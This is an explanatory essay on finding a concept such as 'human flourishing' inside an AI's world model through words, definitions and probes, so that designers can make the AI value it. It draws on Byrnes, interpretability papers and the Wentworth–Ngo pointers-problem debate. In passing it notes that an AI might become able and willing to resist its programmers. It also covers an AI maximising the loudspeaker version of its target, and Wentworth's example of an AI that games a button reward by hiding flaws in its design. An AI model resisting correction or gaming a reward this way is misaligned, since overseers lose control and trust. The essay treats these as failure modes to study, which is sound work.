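# Using words to locate the concept an AI should value

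## Giving value to a concept the AI has already learned

Aligning an AI means giving it the motivations its designers intended. In the usual methods, people reward or correct what the AI does and hope that good motives come with good behaviour. Some proposals instead have the AI learn about the world first, so that it forms concepts of trees, debts, promises and perhaps human flourishing. The designers then pick one of these concepts and make the AI value it.

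To make an AI value a concept it has already learned, its designers first have to find that concept among the network's unlabeled numbers. An obvious method is to say the concept's name, or have the AI read its definition, and look at what becomes active in the network. It is harder to tell whether they have found the AI's concept of, for example, human flourishing, or only its representation of the phrase or of people discussing the subject. Philosophers of language and psychologists have as much to contribute to this question as AI researchers do.

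In 2023, Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher funded by the Astera Institute, published a plan of this type for a particular kind of machine.

### A world model without labels

The machine is a "brain-like" artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do everything human intelligence does, using learning algorithms similar to those a human brain runs over a lifetime. Nobody has built one. Byrnes's review of his work in 2025, *My AGI safety research*, describes it as more like the programs that learned to play Atari games and Go in the 2010s than like large language models.

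He calls the general design model-based reinforcement learning, and explains it in the introduction to his *Valence series* with the example of a ball. Someone expects to find balls at the toy shop, so they have a model of the world. When a ball hits the floor without bouncing, their prediction fails and the model changes, so they don't expect that ball to bounce next time. They want a ball that bounces, so they use the model to decide to buy a different one. Then they drop a ball on their foot to see what will happen. It really hurts, and through reinforcement learning, the idea of doing it again now seems bad.

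The *world model* is the learned part of such a mind that represents and predicts how things are. In Byrnes's account, it learns from scratch, which means it starts with random settings and useless output, then improves. He believes the same of most of the brain. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, which he last revised in January 2026, he estimates that over 90 per cent of the human brain by volume, chiefly the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, starts this way, while the brainstem and hypothalamus work from birth. He expects most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, to disagree strongly, and he finds it hard to tell how many neuroscientists agree with him. The plan could still work if he is wrong about brains, because it needs only an AI whose knowledge nobody wrote in by hand, and trained neural networks already fit that description.

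The world model would contain everything from the usual colour of tyres to a great speechwriter's sense of what moves a crowd, all of it unlabelled. A *concept* here is an internal representation of a kind of thing, a pattern of activity that recurs whenever a thought involves that kind of thing. If the designers want the AI to care about curing Alzheimer's disease, the concept they need may not exist early in training, and if it does exist, they don't know where in the model it is. Byrnes points out that evolution faces the same obstacle. Genes would spread more if brains valued having many descendants, but the genome cannot specify which neurons will represent descendants, because that depends on what each brain learns.

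### How thoughts get their scores

Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, an outside account of Byrnes's picture, describes the learning part of the brain as modeling the world, producing plans and predicting how well those plans will work. The part that makes these predictions is the *value function*, or critic. It gives each thought a score, called *valence*, which is roughly how good or bad the thought seems to the one thinking it.

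Suppose someone thinks, "I could open the window." If the thought's valence is positive, it stays, grows stronger, and probably leads the person to go to the window. If the valence is negative, the brain drops the thought and searches, partly at random, for another. Planning consists of many such episodes, in which the mind imagines courses of action and keeps the ones with high valence.

Valence differs from pleasure. A cold person will climb the stairs to fetch a sweater, even though the climb is no fun, because the thought "I'm getting a sweater" includes the expected warmth and so has positive valence. Valence also attaches to thoughts rather than to the things they are about. The same trip to the gym may have positive valence when thought of as "I'm keeping my New Year's resolution" and negative valence when thought of as "I'm going to that loud, cold, smelly room."

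But to a person who likes the moon, coolness seems to be a property of the moon. Byrnes argues in *Valence & Normativity*, the second part of the series, that this is an illusion. The person's value function has learned a rule of thumb that raises the score of the current thought when the moon concept is active. The moon itself has not changed, and a different brain could apply the opposite rule to it.

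### From the moon to human flourishing

The 2023 plan begins with a story about acquiring such a rule. In the story, the person you admire most, real or fictional, tells you that the moon is the best thing there is. This strikes you with enormous force, perhaps because you are at an impressionable age, and you come away loving the moon. You spend more evenings looking at it. You might collect moon-themed trading cards or volunteer when NASA wants people for a lunar trip, and if a supervillain planned to blow up the moon, you would try hard to stop it. Changing the value of one concept changed how you judged every plan involving the moon, so nobody had to teach you these things one at a time.

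Byrnes accounts for the spread with a simple model. Thoughts consist of pieces, and the valence of the whole is approximately a weighted average of the valences of the pieces:

V(thought) ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + …

Each v is the valence of one concept in the thought, and each w is that concept's weight, which depends on what the thinker is attending to. For example, using invented numbers, the thought of a moon poster on the wall might combine "moon" with a valence of 8 and a weight of 0.6, "poster on a wall" with 0 and 0.3, and "white circle on black" with 1 and 0.1. The thought then scores 4.9. Before the conversion, when "moon" had a valence of 0, it would have scored 0.1, so the poster became attractive through the change to "moon" alone.

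The additive model does not easily explain thoughts that are *against* something. Someone who loves the moon hates the thought "a supervillain will blow up the moon", even though it contains the moon. Byrnes suspects that the mind runs this thought in two steps, with the moon present and then absent, and that the valence follows the drop, but he leaves the details open. Similarly, people who loathe a political movement may love the idea of fighting it. Byrnes answers that "the movement as the target of my indignation" is a separate concept with a positive valence, while the plain concept of the movement keeps its negative one. But without an independent way to tell which concepts a thought contains, one can always explain away a misfit by supposing another concept. It is therefore safer to treat the additive model as a rough guide to how value spreads than as a law for computing what an AI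 would do.

In this plan, the designers train an AI until it understands a good deal about the world, including what people mean by "human flourishing". They find the neural activity that goes with that phrase and edit the value function to give this activity an extremely high valence. To be safe, they might also set the valence of everything else to zero. The AI then favours plans in proportion to how strongly they activate the concept. If every other valence is zero, the formula has only one term left, and a thought's score is just the weight of "human flourishing" in it times a large number. The AI's choices therefore depend heavily on which pattern of activity the designers picked.

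If the edit sets the value of charging its battery to zero, the AI might neglect to charge it. An all-knowing planner would work out that a flat battery is bad for human flourishing, but a real planner needs habits. Byrnes would therefore let the old valences fade gradually while ordinary learning gave new value to whatever proved useful for human flourishing. He concedes that the AI might one day prefer some of those useful things to flourishing itself. The plan also requires making the edit after the AI has formed the concept of flourishing but before it is able and willing to resist its programmers.

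He is less worried about the common concern that the AI would deceive itself into believing that people were flourishing. Someone who loves the moon would reject a plan to protect it by taping a paper circle to the ceiling and resolving to believe that the circle is the moon. They would judge the plan beforehand, using their present values and their present understanding of what the moon is. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the person already values the moon itself, and someone who had only ever cared about white circles overhead would be satisfied with the paper one.

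Byrnes uses "human flourishing" as a placeholder for whatever goal the designers choose. He picked it because he wanted something a mind could recognise in concrete situations, and he thinks the target has to be a single unit in the world model, not a long definition assembled on the spot. He passed over "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal to aim at what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. That idea brings to his mind philosophical blog posts and thought experiments, but no picture of a world in which it has come true.

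### A plan its author calls mediocre

Byrnes called the goal "mediocre alignment". He said he had no strong reason to believe either that the plan would lead to a good future or that it wouldn't. By a good future he meant one much better than the present, which is a far easier target than the best possible one. The plan was the least bad one he knew of, and he would have tried it if someone had published a working algorithm for brain-like AGI the next day.

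A main reason for the low grade is that concepts are loose bundles of associations. The associations that make up "human flourishing" fit together well enough in the world people know. As the AI learns more or the world changes, they may stop fitting together, and the AI will then settle what it cares about in a way that no one controls. For instance, it might prevent people from becoming something better than human because the result would no longer match the word "human".

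Others have rated the plan more highly. *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* ("taxes" being the extra burden of making an AI safe) lists it as one of two plans that are more specific and practical than the rest and have had too little attention. Byrnes has, if anything, grown more doubtful. By the end of 2025, he thought the plan had "severe issues, which might or might not be solvable at all" (*My AGI safety research*). He disliked how poorly it fit with an AI that never stops learning, and it unnerved him that the resulting motives would be unlike those of any agent that has ever existed. His main alternative, building something like human social instincts into the AI's reward, seemed to him no more secure.

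### The way in through words

All of this assumes that someone can find the concept. Programmers have an advantage over the genome here because they can talk to the AI. An AI that understands people when they talk about "human flourishing" must have learned something that corresponds to the phrase. Byrnes suggests letting the AI watch YouTube and noting which neurons become active when a character says those words. Programmers could also evoke the concept with an instruction or a definition. None of these methods requires them to understand the whole world model in advance, which Byrnes doubts they could do. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* he warns that even if careful study could decode any one entry in the model, there would be millions of entries, and they would keep changing.

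Words can't locate every goal that designers might want to give an AI. Suppose they wanted it to value its own sincere helpfulness. They would have to record its internal activity while it was being sincerely helpful, but from the outside, sincere help looks the same as help with an ulterior motive. "Human flourishing" seems easier to locate, since anyone can say the phrase and the designers can record the AI's activity as it listens.

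The word "moon" shows how a word form, its senses, a concept and a referent differ. When an AI hears a lecturer say "moon", the sound is a *word form*, as are the four letters on the slide. The word has more than one *sense*, or meaning: the earth's moon, any natural satellite (Jupiter has dozens of moons), or, in old stories, a month. If the AI follows the lecture, the sound calls up its *concept* of the moon, the same pattern it would use to predict tides or recognise a crescent in a photograph. The *referent* is the thing in the world that the word and the concept stand for, in this case a ball of rock some 380,000 kilometres away.

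The *topic* of the lecture is what the lecture is about. Here the topic is also the referent, but a lecture on unicorns has a topic and no referent, because unicorns don't exist. The *talk* is the event in the hall, in which a person stands at a lectern and makes sounds about the moon for an hour. It happens at a particular place and time, and the moon will still exist after it ends.

While the word sounds, an AI that understands its surroundings is representing the voice, the lecturer, the hall, the subject under discussion and, hopefully, the moon. A recording of its active neurons mixes all of these together. In the Q&A accompanying his plan, Byrnes asked how anyone would know that the neurons stand for human flourishing, rather than for a person saying "human flourishing" or a person saying it in a YouTube video. He granted that the plan could fail in this way, and that the AI should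 learn that the real world is real and videos are not. His remedy was to treat the neurons found using the words as a candidate, and to study when they are active and what they connect to before anyone changes the value function.

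## From a word or definition to an internal pattern

For Byrnes's YouTube method, one recording would not be enough, since it mixes the concept with everything else the AI is representing. The programmers would have to collect many moments at which someone says "human flourishing", average the activity over them, and subtract the average over moments at which nobody says it:

v = (average activity when the phrase is heard) − (average activity at other times)

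The result, v, is a *concept direction*, a list of numbers giving how much more active than usual each neuron is when the AI processes the phrase. Programmers can then measure how far any later thought points in that direction.

The subtraction removes whatever is equally common in both sets of clips. If all the clips come from YouTube, the fact that the AI is watching YouTube mostly drops out, which addresses part of Byrnes's worry. Anything that tends to accompany the phrase remains, including the sound of the words, the presence of a speaker, and perhaps lecterns and an earnest tone. Better comparison clips remove more of this. For example, clips of the same speakers saying "fiscal consolidation" in the same halls would cancel out the speakers and the halls. The sound of the phrase can't cancel, because it is what distinguishes the two sets.

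Some evidence suggests that a network can learn to link a spoken word to a thing from pictures and sound alone. In *Separating the "Chirp" from the "Chat"*, Hamilton, Zisserman and colleagues (2024) trained a network called DenseAV to judge which sounds belonged with which pictures, without telling it what was in either. They then played it a synthetic voice naming 478 kinds of object and checked which parts of a picture matched each name most strongly. On a scale where 100 per cent means that every pixel of the object outranks every other pixel, DenseAV scored 48.7 per cent, against 32.2 per cent for the best earlier system. But the speech it learned from consisted of people describing pictures, so a dog was usually in view when someone said "dog". The method may work less well for "human flourishing", because a YouTube video in which someone says that phrase usually shows a person talking.

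### Training a detector on labels

Byrnes has also sketched a method that uses real examples alongside the words. People would label the videos second by second, marking moments that show human flourishing as well as moments when someone says the phrase. These labels would train what he calls a thought assessor, a learned function that turns the AI's current thought into a number. Researchers who study the insides of networks would call it a *probe*. He expected it to connect most strongly to the AI's concept of human flourishing, if the AI had one, and more weakly to related concepts such as happiness, love and wisdom. As the AI worked, it would then receive reward in proportion to the number. Byrnes called this a lousy method that, with a good deal more thought, had a better than zero chance of working.

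Designers who use a detector don't have to pick out neurons themselves, because training sets the connections. But training rewards anything that predicts the labels, so a detector that responded to the sound of the phrase and to sunlit family picnics might get nearly every label right. A detector could also go out of date, because Byrnes would freeze the detectors when the AI started work while the world model kept learning. He thought the AI might have to come back for more labelled videos from time to time.

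He would also build detectors for programmers to read while testing and monitoring the AI. These would have no influence on what the AI did. He imagined about 30,000 of them, one for each word in the dictionary from "aardvark" to "zooplankton", each detecting whether a thought had something to do with its word. He thought a large set of detectors might add only 1 per cent to the AI's computing needs, though he didn't know. He suggested going further with the hundreds of thousands of concepts in Cyc, a long-running project to write down common sense by hand.

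A detector for anything to do with dogs would respond to a dog, a bag of dog food and the word "dog" in a crossword. That is good enough for a programmer who wants a rough idea of what the AI is thinking about, but it is a poor choice for what the AI should value. An AI that valued everything to do with dogs might accept dog food in place of dogs.

Language-model researchers now have something close to Byrnes's dictionary. *AxBench* (2025) starts from a list of short descriptions, such as "Golden Gate Bridge", and has a language model write the texts that train and test a detector for each one. Its main collection has 500 concepts, and a larger one, which *MetaSteer* (2026) describes, has about 16,000. In one common design, set out in *HyperSteer* (2025), each concept gets a single learned vector w. If h is the network's activity at some point in a text, the detector's output there is

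score = max(0, h · w)

where the dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding up the results. A detector of this kind is therefore a concept direction too, though training has found it instead of subtraction.

These detectors can be accurate. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports results for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, as the chance that a text containing the concept scores higher than a text without it, so guessing would give 0.5. The paper's own method reached 0.937. An older approach sorts a network's activity into recurring patterns without using labels, then attaches a description to each pattern. Using the pattern whose description matched the concept, without searching for a better one, gave only 0.755, so a pattern's description is a poor substitute for testing the pattern on examples. The benchmark contains only text,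 so a detector could get a perfect score by responding to discussion of the Golden Gate Bridge, and the test would not show whether it would respond to the bridge itself in a network with a camera.

### Why two kinds of evidence still leave a mixture

An example with invented numbers shows what happens when designers combine recordings of the phrase with recordings of real scenes. Suppose the relevant activity has four components, all at right angles. C is the shared concept, which is active whether the AI sees people flourishing, reads about it or plans for it. W is the word form, S is the presence of a speaker, and P is the visual appearance of flourishing, such as sunshine and healthy faces.

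| Recording | C | W | S | P | Cosine with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clips with the phrase, minus other clips | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Silent scenes of flourishing, minus matched scenes | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| The two added together | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.77 |

The cosine measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. For the clips with the phrase, it is 0.7 divided by √(0.7² + 1.0² + 0.4²), or about 0.54.

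Suppose the designers used that first direction as the AI's values. A plan that made people flourish without anyone mentioning it might activate C at a strength of 1, and would score 0.7. A plan to have an announcer repeat "human flourishing" over a loudspeaker might activate W and S at a strength of 1 each, and would score 1.4, so the AI would choose the loudspeaker plan.

Adding the silent scenes raises the cosine to 0.77, which is hardly better than using the scenes alone. Because the table's columns are labelled C, W, S and P, a reader can see that the two recordings share only C and can cross out the rest. The programmers' world model would have no such labels. They would have two long lists of neuron activities, and each neuron might take part in all four components. Mixing the recordings in different proportions doesn't isolate C either, because every mixture contains some W and S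 from the clips or some P from the scenes. The best possible mixture has a cosine of about 0.79.

More kinds of recording would help if their errors differ. Suppose the designers add together ten recordings taken from different languages, diaries, drawings and so on, each with 0.8 of C and 1.0 of a by-product found in no other. The cosine rises to 0.93. Now suppose each recording also contains 0.4 of one by-product they all share, perhaps approval, since people seldom mention human flourishing except to praise it. The cosine falls to 0.84, and adding more recordings like these cannot raise it above 0.89. Adding a few clips of someone disparaging human flourishing might help more than adding a thousand lectures in favour of it.

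Real networks also allow more than one answer to where a concept is. In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) studied how BERT, an older language model, represents gender and profession when it reads short biographies. They used different methods to pick out the part of the network's activity that represents gender, then measured how much information about gender that part holds (retention) and how much is left outside it (leakage). Logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, and LEACE, a method designed for erasing concepts, both passed the test that researchers usually apply, since a classifier could tell gender from the part each method found as well as it could from the whole network. But the two parts were different. Removing the one LEACE found left almost no trace of gender, while removing the one logistic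 regression found left plenty.

Naowarat and colleagues also measure purity, which is how poorly a classifier can read another concept from the chosen part, and interference, which is how much removing that part damages the other concept. These are the right measures for W, S and P in the example, but they require labels for the other concepts as well, so the researcher must have thought of the by-products beforehand.

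### Prompting a language model with the word

A language model makes cleaner comparisons possible, because the researcher controls every word it reads. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used a simple recipe on Anthropic's Claude models. He asked the model to "Tell me about" some word and recorded the activity in one layer, or stage of processing, just before the answer began. He did the same for 100 other words and subtracted their average:

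v(word) = h("Tell me about word") − (1/100) × Σ h("Tell me about b")

Here h is the recorded activity, and the sum runs over the 100 baseline words b, which include desks, laughter and justice. The requests differ only in the word, so any activity that comes from being asked a question or preparing to answer one should cancel.

The vectors he obtained were clearly related to the words. When he added a word's vector to the model's activity strongly enough, its answers drifted towards that word. He also told the models that he might plant a thought in them and asked whether they noticed one. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the planted concept in about 20 per cent of trials, and it never reported a thought in 100 trials with nothing planted. It did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", which is mildly encouraging for attempts to locate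 "flourishing".

When the recording is made, the model is about to talk about bread, for example, as Lindsey points out about a related experiment. The vector may therefore contain a readiness to talk about bread as well as the concept of bread. The subtraction doesn't remove this readiness, because in the baseline prompts the model is getting ready to talk about other things, such as desks or laughter.

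*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) measures how much of such a vector relates to what the model can say. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the researchers found the direction that, on average over 1,000 prompts, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. They call this tool the J-lens. They then split vectors made with the "Tell me about" recipe into two parts: one built from 16 of these token directions, and a remainder.

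The part built from token directions typically accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the vector's variance (its squared length), yet it had most of the effect on what the model reported. For instance, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then swapped its choice for another inside the network. When they made the swap using the small part, the new choice reached the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they used the remainder, scaled to the same strength.

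It is not yet known what the other 93 per cent or so does. It may include knowledge about bread that the model uses but cannot report, or it may be largely a side effect of the prompt. This complicates any plan to edit a value function, because if the function responds to the whole vector, it responds mostly to activity that nobody has matched to anything the model would output.

### Phrases of more than one token

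"Human flourishing" is harder to locate than "bread" because it is two words and possibly more than two tokens, since a model might split "flourishing" into "flour" and "ishing". Adding up the directions for the pieces isn't enough, because "black hole" and "hole black" would then get the same vector, as *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) points out.

Gurnee and colleagues got around this by recording how the model arrives at a word. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write short passages to which the word was the natural ending. The passages never used the word and stopped just before it would appear. The researchers ran the model on these passages, averaged its activity at the final position and calculated

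t = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

In this formula, μ_w is the average for passages leading up to the word w, and μ is the average over all passages. The matrix Σ records how the neurons' activities vary together. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which activity varies a lot regardless of the word. The small correction λI keeps the calculation stable. Under certain simplifying assumptions, the resulting direction is the one that best separates passages in which the model is about to output w from the rest.

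This removes the word itself from what the model reads, but the model is still about to write it. The method also needs a few hundred runs per word and a list prepared in advance. For longer phrases, the researchers trained another network to turn any phrase into a direction of this kind, which takes even more computation.

Gong and colleagues found a cheaper way, called Concept Lens. They give the model a short fixed text that asks it to keep a concept in mind, names the concept, and goes on to mention that the capital of France is Paris. They record the activity during the sentence about Paris:

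v(C) = Σ αₜ (hₜ(C) − μₜ)

The sum runs over positions t in that sentence. At each position, hₜ(C) is the activity after the model has read the phrase C, μₜ is the usual activity at that position, and αₜ is a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. At these positions, the model has finished reading the phrase and is processing the sentence about Paris, so the by-products of reading the phrase and of preparing to say it should be weaker.

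The method was tested on 500 words that each of five language models normally reads as a single token. Each word was split in two, so that "airport" became "air" and "port". For 98.0 to 99.8 per cent of the words, depending on the model, the vector built from the pieces was closer to the J-lens direction for the whole word than to those for the other 499 words. Using the first piece alone, or the average of the two pieces, never did better than 66.8 per cent.

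This is good evidence that the method combines the pieces correctly, but weaker evidence that the vector represents airports. The researchers had chosen the weights αₜ by matching directions that make a model say particular words. The correct answers in the test were the same kind of direction for "airport", so a vector that represented only "about to say airport" would have passed.

Their other experiments come closer to testing for the concept itself. They wrote sentences that a model can complete only by working out something the sentences don't name, then replaced the vector for that unnamed concept in the model's activity with the vector for a different one. In 28 to 61 per cent of trials, depending on the model and the version of the method, the answer that fitted the new concept moved into the model's top ten. Random vectors of the same size had this effect in at most 5 per cent of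 trials. Gurnee and colleagues had a similar result with their own directions. When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answered "Russian", but after they swapped Tchaikovsky for Beethoven it answered "German". In both experiments, the model used the new concept to work out something else, which would be hard to explain if the vectors only made it more likely to say a particular word.

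### Definitions in place of names

Some goals have no name. A designer might want an AI to value the kind of help that leaves people better able to manage without it. An AI that had watched enough parents and teachers might well have a concept of this, and a definition might call it up where no single word would. (Definitions can also indicate which sense of an ambiguous word is meant.)

The sentences from Gong and colleagues indicate how well this works, because each describes a concept without naming it. One prompts the model to name the boundary around an object whose gravity is strong enough to trap light. The answer is "event horizon", and the model should form the concept of a black hole on the way to it. Concept Lens put the unnamed concept among its top ten readings for 23 to 62 per cent of the sentences, depending on which of the five models was tested. When the researchers added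 the right concept to the list of candidates, the figure rose to between 80 and 99 per cent. So the description often calls up the concept, but an observer who doesn't know what to look for will often miss it. The researchers also note that a model might not form the intermediate concept at all.

A reverse dictionary takes a definition and returns words that fit it. This is the easier task because the right answer is somewhere in the dictionary's list. A designer with an unnamed goal has no such list, so they would have to take whatever pattern the definition produced and find out afterwards what it was.

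There is an old objection to getting meaning from definitions alone. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Every definition uses more words they don't know, so they never learn what any of them mean. Some words have to be connected to things by something other than definitions. This is usually called grounding. *From Goal-Conditioned to Language-Conditioned Agents via Vision-Language Models* (2024), following Harnad, defines it as linking language to what an agent observes and does.

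Byrnes's AI would not have quite the same problem, because it would have learned about the world before anyone gave it a definition. It would already have connected many of the words in the definition to things it had seen. But a definition can be no better than those connections. If the designers define "flourishing" as "living well", they depend on what the AI has connected to "well".

Robotics researchers have built systems that have the connection from the start. In *Grounded World Model*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) took a network that others had trained to match videos with written descriptions, and trained a world model to predict the future in that network's representations. To carry out an instruction, the robot predicts the results of several actions and takes the one whose result has the highest cosine similarity with the instruction. This is close to what Byrnes wants from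 an edited value function. In simulation, the system completed 87 per cent of 288 tasks with instructions and images it had not seen before, while ten robot-control models trained on the same demonstrations averaged 22 per cent.

*GenRL* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2024) started closer to where Byrnes does, with a world model that had learned from images alone. *GenRL* trained a connector to translate from a video-and-language network into the world model's states. Such networks put a text and a video of the same thing in somewhat different places, so it also trained a small network to move the text to roughly where the video would be. Over 14 tasks, such as making a simulated figure walk or open a microwave, the agents averaged 0.80 on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is expert behaviour.

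These systems get their labels from the people who matched videos with descriptions, and they depend heavily on how good the matching is. When Li and colleagues replaced the predicted futures with the real ones, so that only the matching could go wrong, their system completed 93 per cent of the tasks. With a smaller matching network, it completed 33 per cent. The tasks also suit the method, since a few seconds of video can show whether a robot has put a cube in the right place. That is too little to show whether people are flourishing, and a staged picnic would match a description of flourishing as well as a real one.

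Byrnes's plan needs a single learned unit in the world model, and even a well-grounded definition may not provide one. A commenter proposed that the AI should instead increase the total wellbeing of all sentient beings, weighted by how conscious each is. Byrnes thought this sounded great, but it seemed to him a complicated thought with several steps. An AI reading it would think about wellbeing, then sentience, then weighting and adding. A recording would capture a different pattern at each step, and averaging the patterns would give a blend. Giving that blend a high value might produce an AI that liked thinking about consciousness and addition, whether or not the weighted total increased.

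Having a name isn't enough either. An AI that had read about coherent extrapolated volition might well have a single concept of it, but if that concept, like Byrnes's own, consisted mostly of blog posts, the edit would lead the AI to value blog posts.

The single-unit requirement may be less strict than it sounds, because a long thought can become a unit with practice. Few people who use the idea of inflation go through its definition each time. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) describes something similar in a language model, which was trained on a newly invented word for a concept that previously had only a description, such as "words related to sensory experiences and physical interactions". The training used 670 examples of answers that fitted the description. For four of the five such concepts the researchers tried, the model's answers when given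 the new word fitted the description about as well as the training examples did, or better.

Designers could coin a word for their definition in the same way and train the AI until the word activated a single pattern. In these experiments, though, the concept was a way of writing, and another language model could judge whether an answer fitted it. To train a new word for the wellbeing of all sentient beings, designers would need examples of that wellbeing rising and examples of it falling, and they would have to be able to tell the two apart.

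## The argument that understanding language is enough

A recording made while an AI hears a phrase or reads a definition mixes the concept with other things. But one argument that it must be possible to find the concept through language doesn't depend on how the recording is made. An AI that understands what people say has connected their words to something in its own world model. It has therefore already matched human concepts to its own, and the designers only need to use that match.

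Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. An AI that understands speakers has internal variables for the things they mean.
2. It uses those same variables to reason about the world.
3. Hearing the words activates those variables selectively, without activating much else.
4. People can tell which variables the words activated.

If all four are true, the words locate the concept, and the designers can go on to give it value.

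A variable is anything the world model keeps track of, such as whether the milk in the fridge is sour. Suppose someone tells a household robot that the milk is sour, and the robot stops pouring it into people's tea. The sentence must have changed something the robot uses to plan, so in this case, at least, understanding the words and reasoning about milk involve the same variable. Similar evidence comes from a language model that called the composer of *Swan Lake* German after researchers replaced Tchaikovsky with Beethoven inside it.

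### The pointers problem

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, put much of this argument to the alignment theorist John Wentworth in the comments on Wentworth's 2020 post *The Pointers Problem*. It seemed to Ngo that English sentences removed the difficulty Wentworth had described.

People value things they can't observe. Wentworth wants strangers he will never meet to be happy, which is different from wanting to believe that they are. Photographs of them smiling wouldn't prove that they are happy, because a smile can hide misery. He may also hope that someone who went missing ten years ago is living happily somewhere, and never find out.

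Statisticians call such things latent variables, meaning that a mind infers them from what it observes. Trees and cars are latent variables too, since the eye receives only light. Let Λ stand for a person's latent variables and u for how much the person values a given state of them. The person wants u(Λ) to be high, but can only ever estimate it:

estimate = E[u(Λ) | what the person has observed]

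Here E is an average over the possibilities, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is.

An AI can raise the estimate without raising u(Λ). In Wentworth's example, an AI shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. They rank a world low when they notice mass graves, which they mostly see in pictures of news broadcasts. The AI concludes that they want mass killings kept out of the news.

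It would be better to have the AI pursue u(Λ) itself. But Λ belongs to a person's model of the world, and parts of that model may match nothing in reality. For example, someone may want ghosts to be happy, but there are no ghosts for the AI to help. The concept "tree" has less of this problem, because even an alien with a very different world model could notice that trees form a repeating pattern and that examining one tells it something about the rest.

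The *pointers problem* is to say which functions of which variables, in the world or in another mind's model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. Wentworth took the name from Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, who doubted that a general rule for matching models could settle cases like the ghosts. People often discover that something they cared about doesn't exist, and Demski thought an AI should learn how they would want to deal with that.

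### Whether a sentence finds the variable

Ngo expected an advanced AI to understand very well what he meant by English words, and even what a more intelligent version of himself would want those words to refer to. He asked why that understanding wouldn't solve the problem.

Wentworth answered with the example of an AI whose training rewards it whenever he pushes a button. He promises to push the button if the AI designs a fusion power generator for him. The AI may know exactly what he means and still give him a design with side effects that he won't notice until after he has pushed the button. Ngo agreed, but saw this as a different failure. He thought that an English sentence identifies the right variables in the AI's model, and that making the AI care about them is a separate "motivation problem". Ngo seems right. The example doesn't refute any of the four premises, because the AI lacks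 the value that Byrnes's edit is meant to supply.

Wentworth's better reply concerned the word "find". A variable may exist in the AI without anyone knowing which one it is. Designers need to identify it, or have some other way of referring to it, before they can build anything that depends on it. This reply challenges the premise that people can tell what the words activated. With the black-hole sentences, for example, researchers often missed a concept the model had formed unless it was already on their list.

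Ngo then imagined four aliens who all understand human happiness but are not yet motivated to promote it. The first obeys any command it understands, so a precise English phrase is a sufficient pointer. The second learns through rewards and needs some labelled examples. The third would acquire human values only through neurosurgery, so someone must identify a particular cluster of neurons. The fourth would need millennia of selective breeding. Ngo argued that if a pointer has to be good enough to make the alien act, it depends so heavily on the alien's motivation that it amounts to a whole alignment scheme. Wentworth replied that every case still involves the same task of indicating the intended thing and nothing else.

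Byrnes's AI is like an alien whose values have to be set by neurosurgery, while a language model that follows instructions is closer to an alien that does what it is told. In a later comment on Byrnes's post, a reader argued that GPT-4 and similar systems had more or less solved the problem of telling an AI what people mean. A robot asked for the butter can pass the butter on the table without anyone working out which of its variables stands for butter. This is good evidence that the word is connected to a suitable variable, but it is much less useful for finding that variable, which anyone editing the AI's values directly would need to do.

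Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher who joined the exchange, doubted that the AI would have the right variable. His concept of a fusion generator is fairly concrete and includes safety guidelines, but the AI might have a deeper concept that leaves out most of the details and captures the most efficient way to do fusion. He compared this to physics, where successive theories have used the word "gravity" for rather different things.

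Shimi objects to the premise that an AI which understands speakers has variables for what they mean. The objection is not decisive as it stands. People would complain about a generator that irradiated the garage, and an AI that failed to expect the complaint wouldn't understand them very well. So a capable AI would probably have both the engineer's concept and the customer's. But it is unclear which one the phrase "fusion generator" activates, and which one the AI uses when it designs the machine.

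Another commenter distinguished two possible meanings of "the AI understands what I mean." The AI might translate a person's concepts into its own so that both refer to nearly the same things in the world. Or it might be very good at using the person's words to predict what they will say and do, and at using words to influence them. An AI with the second ability may not have the first.

An AI that understands ghost stories needs some variable for ghosts, or it couldn't predict that the character in the story will run out of the house. But it wouldn't use that variable to predict whether real stairs will creak. The AI has a variable for what speakers mean but doesn't use it to reason about the world beyond the speakers, so the argument's second premise fails for "ghost". The premise plainly holds for "butter", and "human flourishing" could fall anywhere between those two cases.

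### Reasons to expect shared concepts

Wentworth himself has made the most ambitious case for expecting an AI's concepts to resemble people's. LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* page gives his hypothesis in two parts. The first is that, for most physical systems, the information that matters far away from the system is much smaller than a full description of it, and these small summaries are the concepts people use. The second is that a wide variety of minds will learn to use approximately the same concepts.

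*The Plan* (2025), the latest of Wentworth's yearly accounts of his research, explains this with a box of gas. Each time two molecules collide, any uncertainty about their speeds grows. Soon the only facts about the gas's starting state that help anyone predict its behavior are its total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box. This would be as true for a superintelligence as for a person, so both have reason to think about energy, however different their minds are.

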